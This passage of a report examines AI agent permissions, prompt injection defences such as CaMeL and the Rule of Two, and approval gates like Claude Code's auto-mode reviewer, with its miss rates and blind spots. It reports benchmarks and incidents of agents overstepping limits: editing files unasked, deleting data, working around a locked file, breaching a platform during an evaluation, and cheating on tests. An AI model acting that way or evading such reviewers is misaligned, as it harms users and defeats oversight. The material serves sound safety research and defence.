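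Permissions, by contrast, can shrink at each step to what the subtask requires, which Tomašev and colleagues call privilege attenuation. Suppose the refund agent can read orders, message customers and pay refunds of up to $500. To find out when the kettle arrived, it starts a tracking agent that can read only one delivery record. The record contains a courier's note in Polish, so the tracking agent sends only that note to a translation agent. Someone who hijacks the translation agent can therefore read only the note. They could still send back a false translation, so the agents further up should treat the result like any other text from outside.

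However, giving each helper agent only a subset of its parent's permissions does not limit what the helpers can do in total. If the refund agent may pay out $500 a day and starts ten helpers with the same limit, the helpers can together pay out $5,000 a day, even though none has more authority than its parent. All the agents therefore have to draw on one shared budget. Armesto and Kolb (2026) make the more general point in *Toward a Science of Intent* that a company can authorize each step and still prohibit the sequence. For example, many companies let the same employee draft some payments and approve others, but not draft and approve the same one.

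Tomašev and colleagues also want agents to need a separate permission to grant permissions to others. An agent that is good at tracking parcels may be a poor judge of which other agents deserve access, so they suggest that it consult an outside verifier before delegating. If monitoring flags suspicious behavior, every active token down the chain should become invalid immediately. The paper proposes these designs but does not measure how well they work.

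### When an agent may act without asking

Enforced limits cap what an agent can do. Within those limits, the shop still has to decide which actions need approval first, and it can require approval for too many. OpenAI warns that controls obstructing legitimate work can push people toward tools with less oversight.

Armesto and Kolb use the term "delegation envelope" for the set of actions an agent may take without asking. In their example, an employee asks an agent to rebook a trip because a vendor has moved a meeting. The agent may act alone if the trip is domestic, the cabin stays the same and the fare rises by no more than $200. Within those bounds, it can hold a fare and draft a message to the traveler. It has to ask about an increase close to the cap, and it needs approval to change an international itinerary.

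An action falls inside the envelope if it meets four conditions: it is what the user meant, it rests on evidence the agent is allowed to use, it follows a permitted method, and someone with the authority to allow it has done so. Finding the cheapest flight using an outdated travel policy would fail the evidence condition, even if the flight was a good choice. Software can check some of these conditions exactly, but the agent can only estimate others, such as what the user meant. Armesto and Kolb therefore require a minimum probability that all four hold, and they raise it for more severe actions.

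They do not say how high the minimum should be, but a comparison of costs supplies a figure. Let *p* be the agent's confidence that an action is right, *L* the loss if it is wrong and *c* the cost of asking. If the agent acts unasked, the expected loss is (1 − *p*) × *L*. If it asks, and the person always gives the right answer, the cost is *c*. Acting is cheaper when (1 − *p*) × *L* is less than *c*, which rearranges to:

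*p* > 1 − *c* / *L*

The agent should act without asking only if the probability that it is wrong, multiplied by the resulting loss, is less than the cost of asking. Suppose asking costs the shop $2 in staff time and delay, and a wrong refund loses the full amount. The agent then needs more than 90% confidence to issue a $20 refund and more than 99.96% to issue a $5,000 refund. If the loss could not exceed $2, asking would never be worthwhile.

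| Loss if wrong | Confidence needed to act unasked | Error-free cases needed to support that figure |
|---|---|---|
| $20 | 90% | about 30 |
| $200 | 99% | about 300 |
| $5,000 | 99.96% | about 7,500 |

The rule depends on the agent's confidence being calibrated, meaning that when it reports 99% confidence, it is right 99% of the time. Current models aren't reliably calibrated. Tomašev and colleagues describe them as prone to overconfidence, and Dykstra (2026) notes in *Accountable partial understanding* that the confidence they express is only weakly tied to their reliability. Poor calibration does the most damage where the stakes are highest. An agent that reports 99.96% confidence on $5,000 refunds but is right only 99% of the time will lose the shop an average of $50 per refund to avoid the $2 cost of asking.

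The shop could judge the agent by its track record instead of its reports, but building that record can take a long time, as the table's last column shows. By a standard statistical rule, a run of *n* cases without an error shows with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 3/*n*. A busy shop can collect 30 correct $20 refunds in a morning, but hardly any shop will ever see 7,500 comparable $5,000 refunds, so it makes more sense to require the agent to ask before each of those.

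The rule also assumes that the person the agent asks is reliable. If the person catches only a share *q* of the errors, asking prevents only that share of the loss, and the threshold becomes 1 − *c* / (*q* × *L*). With an employee who catches half the errors, the threshold for a $20 refund falls from 90% to 80%. The agent should then ask less often because the answers are less useful. For a $5,000 refund, the shop would do better to find a stronger check or stop letting the agent issue such refunds.

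A third difficulty is that the formula treats each action separately, so an agent could split a $5,000 refund into 250 small ones and need only 90% confidence for each. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, agents that consulted the principal overreached less often (14.0% of runs) than those that did not (21.6%). Asking did not necessarily cause the difference, because the tasks on which agents chose to ask may have differed from the rest.

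### When an outsider uses the agent's authority

Unlike the failures discussed so far, prompt injection requires someone who wishes the principal harm. An outsider without credentials plants text that tricks the agent into misusing its own valid ones. Security engineers call a program in this position a confused deputy. A payment system that checks only the credential will accept the resulting request, because it really does come from the shop's agent.

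The problem arises because a language model receives the shop's instructions, the customer's message and the order record all as text, and has to work out which parts to obey. Dykstra compares this with a human colleague, whom an outsider can manipulate only through social engineering, which companies train their staff to resist. Anyone who can influence what an agent reads can try to steer it. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) describes a competition in which 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts on 13 frontier models, and no model withstood all of them.

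Permissions limit the damage here just as they do for the agent's own mistakes. An attacker who takes over the refund agent can get a refund of at most $500, and only to the card that paid for the order. But within those limits the attacker has all the agent's authority, so developers have also looked for designs in which outside text cannot direct the agent's actions.

### Keeping untrusted text away from the controls

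CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) divides the work between two models. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes a privileged model that sees only the trusted request and writes a plan for it as a program in a restricted form of Python. A quarantined model reads the untrusted material, but it can only return values to the program and cannot call tools. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls.

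For the cracked kettle, the privileged model might write a plan that takes an order number from the customer's message, looks up the order, checks the delivery date and refunds the price. The quarantined model reads the message and returns the order number. The message cannot add a step to the plan, because the plan already exists and the privileged model never reads the message.

The message could still supply a wrong value, such as someone else's order number. CaMeL therefore labels every value with its source and permitted readers, and the interpreter checks those labels against a policy before each tool call. The shop's policy could require that the card number come from the order record. The interpreter would then block a refund to a card number that the customer typed in, even if neither model had flagged it.

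The separation rules out some useful work. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) identifies tasks in which the untrusted material sets out the steps, as when a supplier's web page explains how to return a faulty batch. The planner cannot write those steps without reading the page, which would break the isolation. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) finds that the labels also miss some of the ways one piece of data can influence another, and concludes that CaMeL offers no sound guarantee for agents that write and run arbitrary code. Systems with several agents need further work, since text planted in a database can reach the agent that queries it and then the agent that receives the answer. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) extends the design to these systems and predicts that the loss of usefulness will shrink as models get better at planning and writing code.

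Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is simpler to apply. It lists three properties an agent can have: processing untrustworthy input, having access to private data or sensitive systems, and being able to change things or communicate externally. Until developers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these in one session. An agent that needs all three should work under supervision, with a person approving its actions or some other reliable check.

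The refund agent has all three properties, since it reads messages from strangers, sees customers' orders and pays out money. The shop could have an employee approve each refund, or it could split the job between two agents. The first would read the message and fill in a form that accepts only an order number and a reason from a fixed list. The second, which would never see the message, would decide on the refund and pay it. Splitting the job loses some flexibility, because an unusual problem will not fit the form.

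Meta says the rule addresses the worst results of prompt injection and does not protect against an agent's own mistakes or excessive privileges. That limit matters in a case like Yue's, where the agent could read mail from strangers, see private messages and delete them. The rule would have called for human approval, which she had already asked for. Her safeguard failed because it was an instruction to the model, so the rule would have helped her only if software had enforced the approval.

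### The July 2026 test of coding agents

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a prompt injection test of two coding agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs, which ran each of 72 scenarios ten times against each configuration, using the versions of the agents available on July 17. An attack counted as a success if, outside a test, it would have led to an irreversible harmful action such as leaking sensitive data or committing fraud. Claude Code's auto mode and Codex's Auto-review both use an automated reviewer, a separate model or program that allows or blocks an agent's proposed actions.

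| Product and mode | Model | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, auto mode | Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | 0% for each |
| Claude Code, permission checks bypassed | Anthropic's latest models | 0.09% on average |
| Codex, Auto-review | GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.83% |
| Codex, Full Access | GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.03% |

The Claude models resisted nearly every attack even without the reviewer, so this test provides little evidence of how much protection auto mode adds for them. More attacks succeeded against Codex without its reviewer, and adding the reviewer cut the attack success rate to less than a third of what it had been.

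Several features of the test make the comparison between companies less certain. Anthropic paid for the test and sells one of the products. Trajectory Labs tuned the attacks on Claude Opus 4.7, an earlier Anthropic model that was not tested. Attacks tuned on one Claude model might work better on other Claude models, which would have made the test harder for Anthropic, but Anthropic may also have trained its newer models against weaknesses it had found in the older one. Both products used a generic browser tool that Trajectory Labs had built, so the test did not cover the safeguards in each company's own browser extension. OpenAI also released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the figures, which Anthropic acknowledges could change the results.

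Zero successes in 720 attempts is also limited evidence, because the attempts were ten runs each of 72 scenarios, and runs of the same scenario have much in common. If we count only the scenarios, the rule used above for refunds shows that the data are compatible with a success rate of up to about 4% on new ones, compared with about 0.4% if all 720 attempts were independent. The scenarios were also fixed in advance, whereas a real attacker can study a product and keep trying.

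Within weeks, on August 26, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported an attack that got past auto mode with Opus 5 in three or four of every five runs, depending on the setup. The samples are tiny, as Rehberger himself says. Crosley, in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, points out that the attack was not among the 72 scenarios, so both results can be correct.

Readers also cannot tell from companies' own figures which agent is safest. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, about 0.05% of one set of direct attacks through chat succeeded, while attacks that arrived through tools and outside content succeeded more often. Attacks of the second kind matter most to a shop whose agent reads customers' messages. VentureBeat compared four developers' published disclosures and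 found that they differ in ways that rule out a quick comparison.

Even a very low attack success rate may be too high for an agent that anyone can write to. At 0.09% per attempt, an attacker who sent 1,000 independent messages would have about a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. The agent's permissions would then determine what the attacker gains. Willison (2026) had predicted a disaster in coding-agent security for 2026. After Anthropic's announcement, he wrote that he would love to be wrong but wanted more independent confirmation. In the meantime, he planned to work on running agents without access to data or tools that could do harm if triggered in the wrong way.

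## Whether agents stay within their authority

An agent can exceed its authority without an attacker's help, as when PocketOS's coding agent deleted the database and OpenClaw began deleting Summer Yue's email. Permissions limit what an agent can do, but they rarely match each request exactly. The refund agent can pay $500 even when an employee has only asked whether a customer qualifies for a refund. In 2026, several research groups tested what agents do with access they haven't been asked to use.

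### Overreach that breaks nothing

Suppose an employee asks the agent whether the cracked kettle qualifies for a refund, and the agent says yes and adds that it has already paid the $60. The employee had only asked a question, and the decision to pay was hers. A test for harm would count this as safe behavior, because the customer was owed the money and the amount was right. But if the agent later misreads the returns policy and pays by mistake, she will again learn of the payment too late to stop it.

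Coding agents sometimes edit files when the user has only asked a question. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) cut off 100 real coding sessions partway through and had a model play the user, asking only "how" and "why" questions. Moonshot's Kimi K3 edited files anyway in 31 sessions, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 15 and GPT-5.6 Terra in 6. When the simulated user asked how feasible a change was, DeepSeek V4 Pro replied that it was fully feasible and that it had already made the change. Some of the edits affected only comments or documentation, which a user might not mind.

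Many of the incidents that users complain about also do little damage. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 reports of misbehaving agents from public posts. A language model labeled 43.4% of them as overeagerness. It rated 40.7% of all the reports as involving no real damage and 3.4% as severe. The site's creators have not verified the reports.

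### AuthorizationBench

Zhang and colleagues built AuthorizationBench, a set of test tasks that counts overreach whether or not it does harm. Each task has an "authorization contract" that lists the principal's instruction, the criteria for completing the task, and the actions outside the agent's authority. In one task, a user asks an agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum. The agent completes the task by reporting the correct fix, but it has no authority to post on the forum because the user never agreed to that use of their account. One agent posted a reply containing sensitive code and then reported the correct fix, so the benchmark records both a completed task and an overreach.

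The researchers started from 44 documented cases in which an agent had exceeded its authority. They expanded these to 286 tasks in ten fields, including finance and health care, by varying the setting, the stakes and the pressure on the agent. The pressure might be a vague instruction, a forbidden shortcut, or someone without authority who makes a forbidden action sound reasonable. In 118 tasks, it is malicious text. In every task, the forbidden action is technically possible, but the agent can complete the task without it. A simulated user answers the agent's questions and refuses any proposal outside the contract.

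Zhang and colleagues ran every task with four models, each at low and high reasoning effort and in three harnesses, for a total of 24 configurations and 6,864 runs. Agents overreached in 19.2% of runs. Across configurations, the rate ranged from 10.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6% for GLM 5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, both at high reasoning effort in OpenAI's harness.

Across the 24 configurations, task completion was uncorrelated with whether agents overreached their authority. Overreach occurred in 19.1% of completed runs. Agents also overreached in runs they failed to complete. In one of these, a user asked for this quarter's target figure, which was in the agent's workspace. Gemini 3.8 Flash searched the user's home directory, read a private finance file there and ran out of steps before finishing.

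| What differed between runs | Share of runs with overreach |
|---|---|
| Reasoning effort | 19.3% at low effort, 19.1% at high effort |
| Whether the forbidden action did direct harm | 17.9% with harm, 20.8% without |
| Source of the pressure | 17.6% from malicious text, 23.5% from ordinary circumstances |
| Whether the agent consulted its principal before finishing | 14.0% if it did, 21.6% if it did not |

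More reasoning made no overall difference. Individual configurations moved by up to six percentage points in either direction, but none of those changes was statistically significant. The gap between harmful and harmless overreach could also be due to chance. Tasks in which the forbidden action did no direct harm accounted for 36.6% of all overreach, and a harm-based test would have missed those cases.

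The comparison of pressures uses 87 pairs of tasks that differ only in whether the pressure is malicious. All four models overreached more under ordinary pressure. One likely reason is that developers have worked hard to make models resist planted commands, whereas a tempting shortcut looks like normal work. A shop that tested its refund agent only against attackers would miss the conditions in which these agents overreached most.

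The last row of the table shows only an association. It persisted after Zhang and colleagues adjusted for model, harness, reasoning effort and field, but an agent that notices a boundary is probably more likely both to ask about it and to respect it, so forcing a less observant agent to ask might achieve little. Testing this would require randomly assigning some runs to ask. The simulated user was also always available and never approved a forbidden action, whereas a real employee may be unavailable, or may tire of questions and approve too readily. Models that asked more did not always overreach less. Claude Sonnet 5 consulted its principal in 45.6% of runs and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 8.3%, yet Sonnet overreached more often under ordinary pressure in the paired tasks, at 25.1% compared with 21.6% for Gemini.

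The data from Zhang and colleagues do not support their claim that a user who delegates five tasks can expect overreach in one of them. All the tasks are based on known failures and put pressure on the agent to repeat them, so the rate in routine work could be far lower. The test could also miss overreach, because the judge checked only for the actions listed in each contract and runs stopped after about five minutes or 35 turns, too soon for problems that develop over days. The figures are more useful for comparing conditions than for predicting how often an agent will overreach at work.

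### What users complain about

Everyday use is harder to measure because users often do not notice what an agent has done. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, searched 163,487 Reddit posts about agents and found 6,623 descriptions of an agent handling delegated work in a way the user did not expect. They sorted these descriptions into 23 categories. In 7.5% of them, the agent did work outside the task. In another 4.2%, it took consequential actions without asking, and in 1.2% it asked when it should have proceeded.

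People are probably more likely to post about a deleted file than about an unnecessary question, so these figures do not show that failing to ask is three or four times as common as asking too much.

Mittal and colleagues showed descriptions of the failures to 73 experienced users to check how well the posts reflected experience. How often a failure appeared on Reddit had no relation to how many participants had encountered it. Participants also considered the most severe failures the hardest to notice. Complaints may therefore undercount the most severe overreach, though only 14 to 17 people rated each category.

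### Stating the limits

The wording of a request can change how often an agent overreaches. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents harmless requests, such as tidying a folder. In one scenario, the folder held two junk files, two project files and an old-looking file with the only copy of the passwords for a live system. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, deleted all five files, whereas a careful agent would have deleted the junk and asked about the rest.

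The researchers prepared two versions of each of 76 scenarios, identical except that one stated what the user had consented to, and ran both in Claude Code. Removing the statement raised overreach from 0.0% to 17.1% with GLM-4.6 and from 3.9% to 15.8% with Sonnet 4.6. A benchmark that states the limits may therefore mostly test whether an agent can follow a list, which ordinary users seldom provide.

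The size of the effect is less certain. Qu and colleagues chose the 76 scenarios by hand and say that the result is an upper bound. When they also randomly varied the wording, files and distractions in a larger set, the difference for GLM-4.6 shrank to 2.6 percentage points. Even so, *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) reports a large effect in another set of tasks. Without scope statements, Claude Code left out-of-scope changes behind in 13 of 128 tasks, Codex in 54 and Qwen Code in 24. Adding the statements reduced all three counts to zero.

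Qu and colleagues found an even larger difference between harnesses. Sonnet 4.6 overreached in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code but only 1.1% in OpenHands, which they describe as asking before it continues. Despite this caution, OpenHands completed slightly more tasks. In AuthorizationBench, however, overall rates differed by less than two percentage points across three harnesses, including OpenHands. OpenHands' advantage in the earlier test probably came from how it handled pauses there, which another installation may not reproduce.

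An explicit rule does not stop every model. In another of Lim and Neo's scenarios, a coding agent had to change a file that turned out to be locked. Without a rule, all three models tried to get around the lock in at least 87 of 100 sessions, perhaps because they took the lock for a fault. When Lim and Neo added a project rule against editing or unlocking such files, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro no longer tried to get around the lock, but Kimi K3 still did in 13 sessions. In one of these, it described the rule as a hard constraint and concluded, "I need to work around it."

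### When only a forbidden action works

An agent faces the most pressure to exceed its authority when it cannot finish its task within the limits. Caldwell, Harley and colleagues (2026) created 30 such tasks for *ScopeBench*, based on authorized security tests, in which a client hires someone to probe its systems but puts parts of them off limits. The requested information was always in an off-limits part, so the right response was to search only where the client allowed and stop after finding nothing.

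The researchers ran eight models with and without the limits. The models completed between 12.2% and 81.1% of the tasks without limits, and stayed within scope in 34.4% to 86.7% of runs with them. Claude Opus 4.8 completed more tasks without limits than Claude Sonnet 4.6 (81.1% against 71.1%) and stayed within scope much more often when limits applied (70.0% against 34.4%). Trinity Large Thinking stayed within scope most often but completed only 12.2% of the tasks without limits. It may often have been too weak to reach the limits, so a buyer should look at both scores.

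Checking only the results would miss many violations. In 227 of the 1,440 runs with limits, the agent submitted the requested information, which it could only have obtained by crossing the boundary. A second model read the records of the remaining runs and flagged 331 more. In 46 of those, the agent had obtained the information but not submitted it, so its manager would have seen only a failed task. The second model was too strict. An expert reviewed 50 of the runs it flagged and agreed on 36. Caldwell and colleagues treat the violation rates as an upper bound on the rates for work that an agent can complete legitimately. Writing the limits as a formal list of rules instead of a casual message made no consistent difference.

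Cheating on tests is closely related to exceeding authority. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the AI security company Gray Swan, includes a measure of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) says this measure covers fooling the scoring system, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. One agent that was supposed to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it. The figures below are averages over 25 scenarios, from Gray Swan's own page and a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

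| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Results vary much more between models in Gray Swan's test than in AuthorizationBench, and the models rank in a different order. Gemini 3.8 Flash had the worst result of the 20 models in Gray Swan's test, but it overreached less often than GLM 5.3 in AuthorizationBench's paired tasks. A shop should therefore not assume that a model with a low cheating score will also stay within a refund limit.

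A test can also cause harm outside the test. In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. InternetUA reports that the agents were looking for answers to the evaluation. However, METR, an independent evaluator that investigated the break-in, concluded that they mainly seemed to be trying to learn how the evaluation was scored.

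### Competing explanations and their remedies

Researchers have offered several explanations for overreach, and each points to a different remedy. The simplest is vague instructions. A request such as "tidy this folder" leaves the agent to guess where the job ends, and people can disagree about that too. In one AuthorizationBench task, a user asked an AI agent to send a list of performance dates to a booking agent, and the AI agent added the venues, cities and ticket tiers. A human reviewer counted this as overreach, but the model that judged the runs did not.

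If vagueness is the cause, principals should state the limits, and agents should ask when those limits are unclear. The experiments with scope statements support this, as does the fact that two of Lim and Neo's three models stopped at an explicit rule. But vagueness cannot explain why agents exceeded their authority in ScopeBench, where the instructions stated the limits, or why Kimi K3 worked around a rule it had just acknowledged. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), a study of cheating on security tasks, found that the strictest instructions reduced cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. Users also cannot list every action they would object to.

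Another explanation is that developers often train agents by rewarding them for completing tasks. If the reward depends only on the final result, an agent that unlocks a file and finishes scores better than one that stops to ask. Lim and Neo note that Moonshot suspects that training on long tasks made Kimi K3 too proactive. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which counts any action outside a test's scope as cheating, found attempts to cheat in every model it examined. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives rates of 14.1% for GPT-5.4 and 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7. The institute attributes the behavior substantially to training techniques, not just capability, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

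On this account, the main remedy must come from developers. They would have to score how an agent finishes a task as well as whether it does, and reward it for stopping when it should. Customers can only choose between models. The evidence for this account is only suggestive, because the overreach studies all tested finished models, whose training differs in many ways at once. A direct test would train two copies of one model on the same tasks and penalize overreach in only one.

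A third possible explanation is lost context, which a harness can reduce by copying rules word for word after compaction. This fits Yue's case but can explain little of the overreach in AuthorizationBench, where runs were short. One of the benchmark's three harnesses did no compaction, and agents in it overreached about as often as in the other two.

Agents that work together may also learn to overreach from each other. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran experiments with 20,111 agents that could see their teammates' earlier work. Of those that saw a cheat the checks had accepted, 94% cheated too. Labeling the cheat as rejected did not stop most agents from copying it. A company that catches an agent cheating should therefore remove that work from the shared record as well as correct it.

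A team can narrow down the cause by running the same tasks under different conditions. If overreach stops once the request states the limits, the instructions were too vague. If it appears only after the context is compacted, the harness is probably losing the rule. An agent that can quote the rule but breaks it anyway needs a different model or a permission that blocks the action. Permissions work whatever the cause, but researchers have mostly tested them against attackers. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) reviewed 39 papers and found that none of those on access control addressed harmless requests that lead an agent out of scope.

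## Approving actions before they take effect

The shop can use a permission to stop the refund agent from paying $5,000, but not to decide whether a particular $60 refund should go out today. It can add an approval gate for that decision, which holds a proposed action until a person or a program allows it. The model outputs its tool call as usual, and the harness holds the call until the person or program responds.

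An employee or an automated reviewer can decide whether to approve each refund. The shop can also write standing rules, for example to allow any refund below $50 and require approval for the rest.

| Who or what decides | What the decision rests on | Possible answers | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person, for each action | A short prompt, plus what the person remembers of the task | Allow or deny | The person approves out of habit, or cannot tell from the prompt what the action will do |
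| An automated reviewer | Usually the user's request and the agent's tool calls | Allow, block or pass to a person | The reviewer takes a related request for consent, or misses effects that the command's text does not show |
| Standing rules | The type of action, its amount or its recipient | Allow, block or ask | The rule is too broad for the case, or says "ask" and leaves the decision open |

### A person approves each action

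Claude Code used to ask its user before running most commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these prompts, and by August 2026 Anthropic put the figure at 97%. Most of the commands were probably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users were careless. But when users approve nearly every prompt, one who stops reading them will rarely notice any difference.

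Approval fatigue is the tendency to start approving actions without looking once there have been many similar prompts. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that both Anthropic and the AI company Perplexity identify it as a core vulnerability, and adds that attackers may learn to induce it.

Many users respond to approval prompts by turning them off. Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had at some point bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system). A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks bypassed. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weak user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had let the agent run without asking for approval. In 31, the user had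 approved a prompt that gave little idea of what would happen. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the script contains.

Better prompts help with that last problem. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an outside auditor summary totals only. Text planted in a vendor's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is unremarkable. Only someone who knows how the agent made the file can see that sending it breaks the user's rule.

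Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers make 12 decisions each, half of them about malicious requests. Participants approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests when they saw a short description of the action, 43.3% when they saw its exact details, and 32.5% when they also saw the user's original instruction and a full log. The approval rate was lowest, at 24.2%, when they saw the same facts as in the log joined into a statement of the consequence, such as that the attachment contained raw invoice rows.

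Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The final gain is uncertain because only 20 people used each version, and the last two versions may not differ at all. The better prompts also took longer to read. The median was 33 seconds for the consequence statement and 16 for the short description. An employee approving 100 refunds a day would spend about 55 minutes on them instead of 27, and might stop reading the prompts long before the last refund.

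### How Claude Code's auto mode decides

Auto mode replaces most of these prompts with an automated reviewer. Anthropic made auto mode the default on several Claude Code plans in August 2026, and its November documentation lists it as the default for interactive terminal sessions on every plan.

Anthropic lets the agent read files and edit those inside the project folder without review, since a user can normally inspect and reverse such edits. The reviewer handles actions with more potential for damage, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the folder. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, which might persuade it to approve something dangerous. It doesn't receive tool outputs either, because planted instructions usually appear there.

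The reviewer makes up to two passes. In the first, it gives a yes or no without reasoning and leans toward blocking. If it flags the action, it reasons through the case in a second pass before deciding. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff, the first pass alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the second pass cut this to 0.4%. But on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far, the second pass also raised the share of dangerous actions missed from 6.6% to 17%. The 17% represents only about nine misses, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

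In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer had recognized the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, a user might say "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), and the reviewer would take this as permission to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried rewording the reviewer's instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

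When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way to proceed. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code switches to manual approval by the user. If the agent is running unattended, the program stops instead. Claude Code also denies an action if the reviewer's check returns no verdict, as in an outage.

The reviewer must never approve certain actions, even at the user's request. Anthropic calls these hard denies, and they include sending code or secrets to an outside destination. A user who wants to take one of these actions has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. Organizations can add their own hard denies.

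A hard deny still depends on a model recognizing that an action is forbidden. For actions that must never run, Anthropic's configuration guide recommends a separate deny rule, which software applies before the action reaches the reviewer and which developers cannot override. A shop that never wants its agent to export the customer list should use a deny rule, and keep the reviewer for cases that need judgment.

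### 1,053 testers and one dangerous command

In August 2026, Anthropic published a comparison of auto mode with human approval. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

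The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 (89.0%). Testers blocked about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Fatigue is the obvious explanation for the decline, but testers who click through prompts quickly may also be more likely to reach 50 prompts.

Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and that testers blocked 6 that auto mode allowed. Testers blocked 143 commands in total, so auto mode and testers both blocked 137 (143 − 6). Neither blocked the remaining 110 of the 1,053 commands (1,053 − 137 − 6 − 800).

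| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Requiring approval from both auto mode and a person would have stopped 943 commands (89.6%), only 0.6 percentage points more than auto mode alone. If the testers' errors had been independent of auto mode's, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands that auto mode missed. They caught 6, so those commands were probably harder for people to spot as well.

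The people in this study approved prompts in a test environment, with none of their own code at risk. A developer might look harder at a command that could delete their own work. The study also tested only dangerous commands, so a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Auto mode's 0.4% rate of false blocks makes it unlikely that it scored well by blocking too much, but that figure came from a different test and probably an earlier version. Anthropic, which sells the product, designed the comparison.

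Its data from real use support the same conclusion, but less strongly. Among sessions that its safety systems flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

Despite these results, Anthropic advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The study did not test that kind of review, so its results do not contradict the advice. An engineer who approves one database change a week knows the system, has something to lose and sees few prompts. The engineer also knows what they meant by the request, and misreading that was auto mode's most common error.

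### What the reviewer isn't told

Automated reviewers do much worse when an action looks ordinary but breaks an unstated limit. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* tested the reviewers built into three coding agents on routine maintenance tasks. Claude Code's reviewer approved 13 of 24 out-of-scope actions, Qwen Code's 28 of 35, and Codex's 78 of 84. The reviewers also blocked 10% to 37% of authorized actions. None blocked out-of-scope actions at a significantly higher rate than authorized ones.

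In one task, a user asked an agent to delete old experiment files without saying whose. The agent proposed deleting a colleague's files, and the reviewer approved. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared in neither the request nor the tool outputs. In Anthropic's study, the danger was clear from the commands themselves, which probably explains much of the gap between the two results.

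More capable reviewers did not solve this problem. Replacing Claude Code's reviewer with Claude Opus 5.5 reduced misses from 10 of 24 to 1 of 24, but only because the new model refused to answer at the second stage and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. On another set of tasks, where every action was authorized, the replacement increased false blocks from 23 to 134 out of 224.

Stating the limits worked much better. With one added sentence on what the agent could change, the three reviewers missed between 8% and 26% of the 143 actions, and false blocks fell to 2% or 3%. Explicit limits also make tool outputs more useful, because a reviewer that learns a file belongs to a colleague needs to know that colleagues' files are off limits. In a related test of nine models, tool outputs did not reduce misses under the original requests, but they cut misses from 9% to 2% when the limits were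 explicit.

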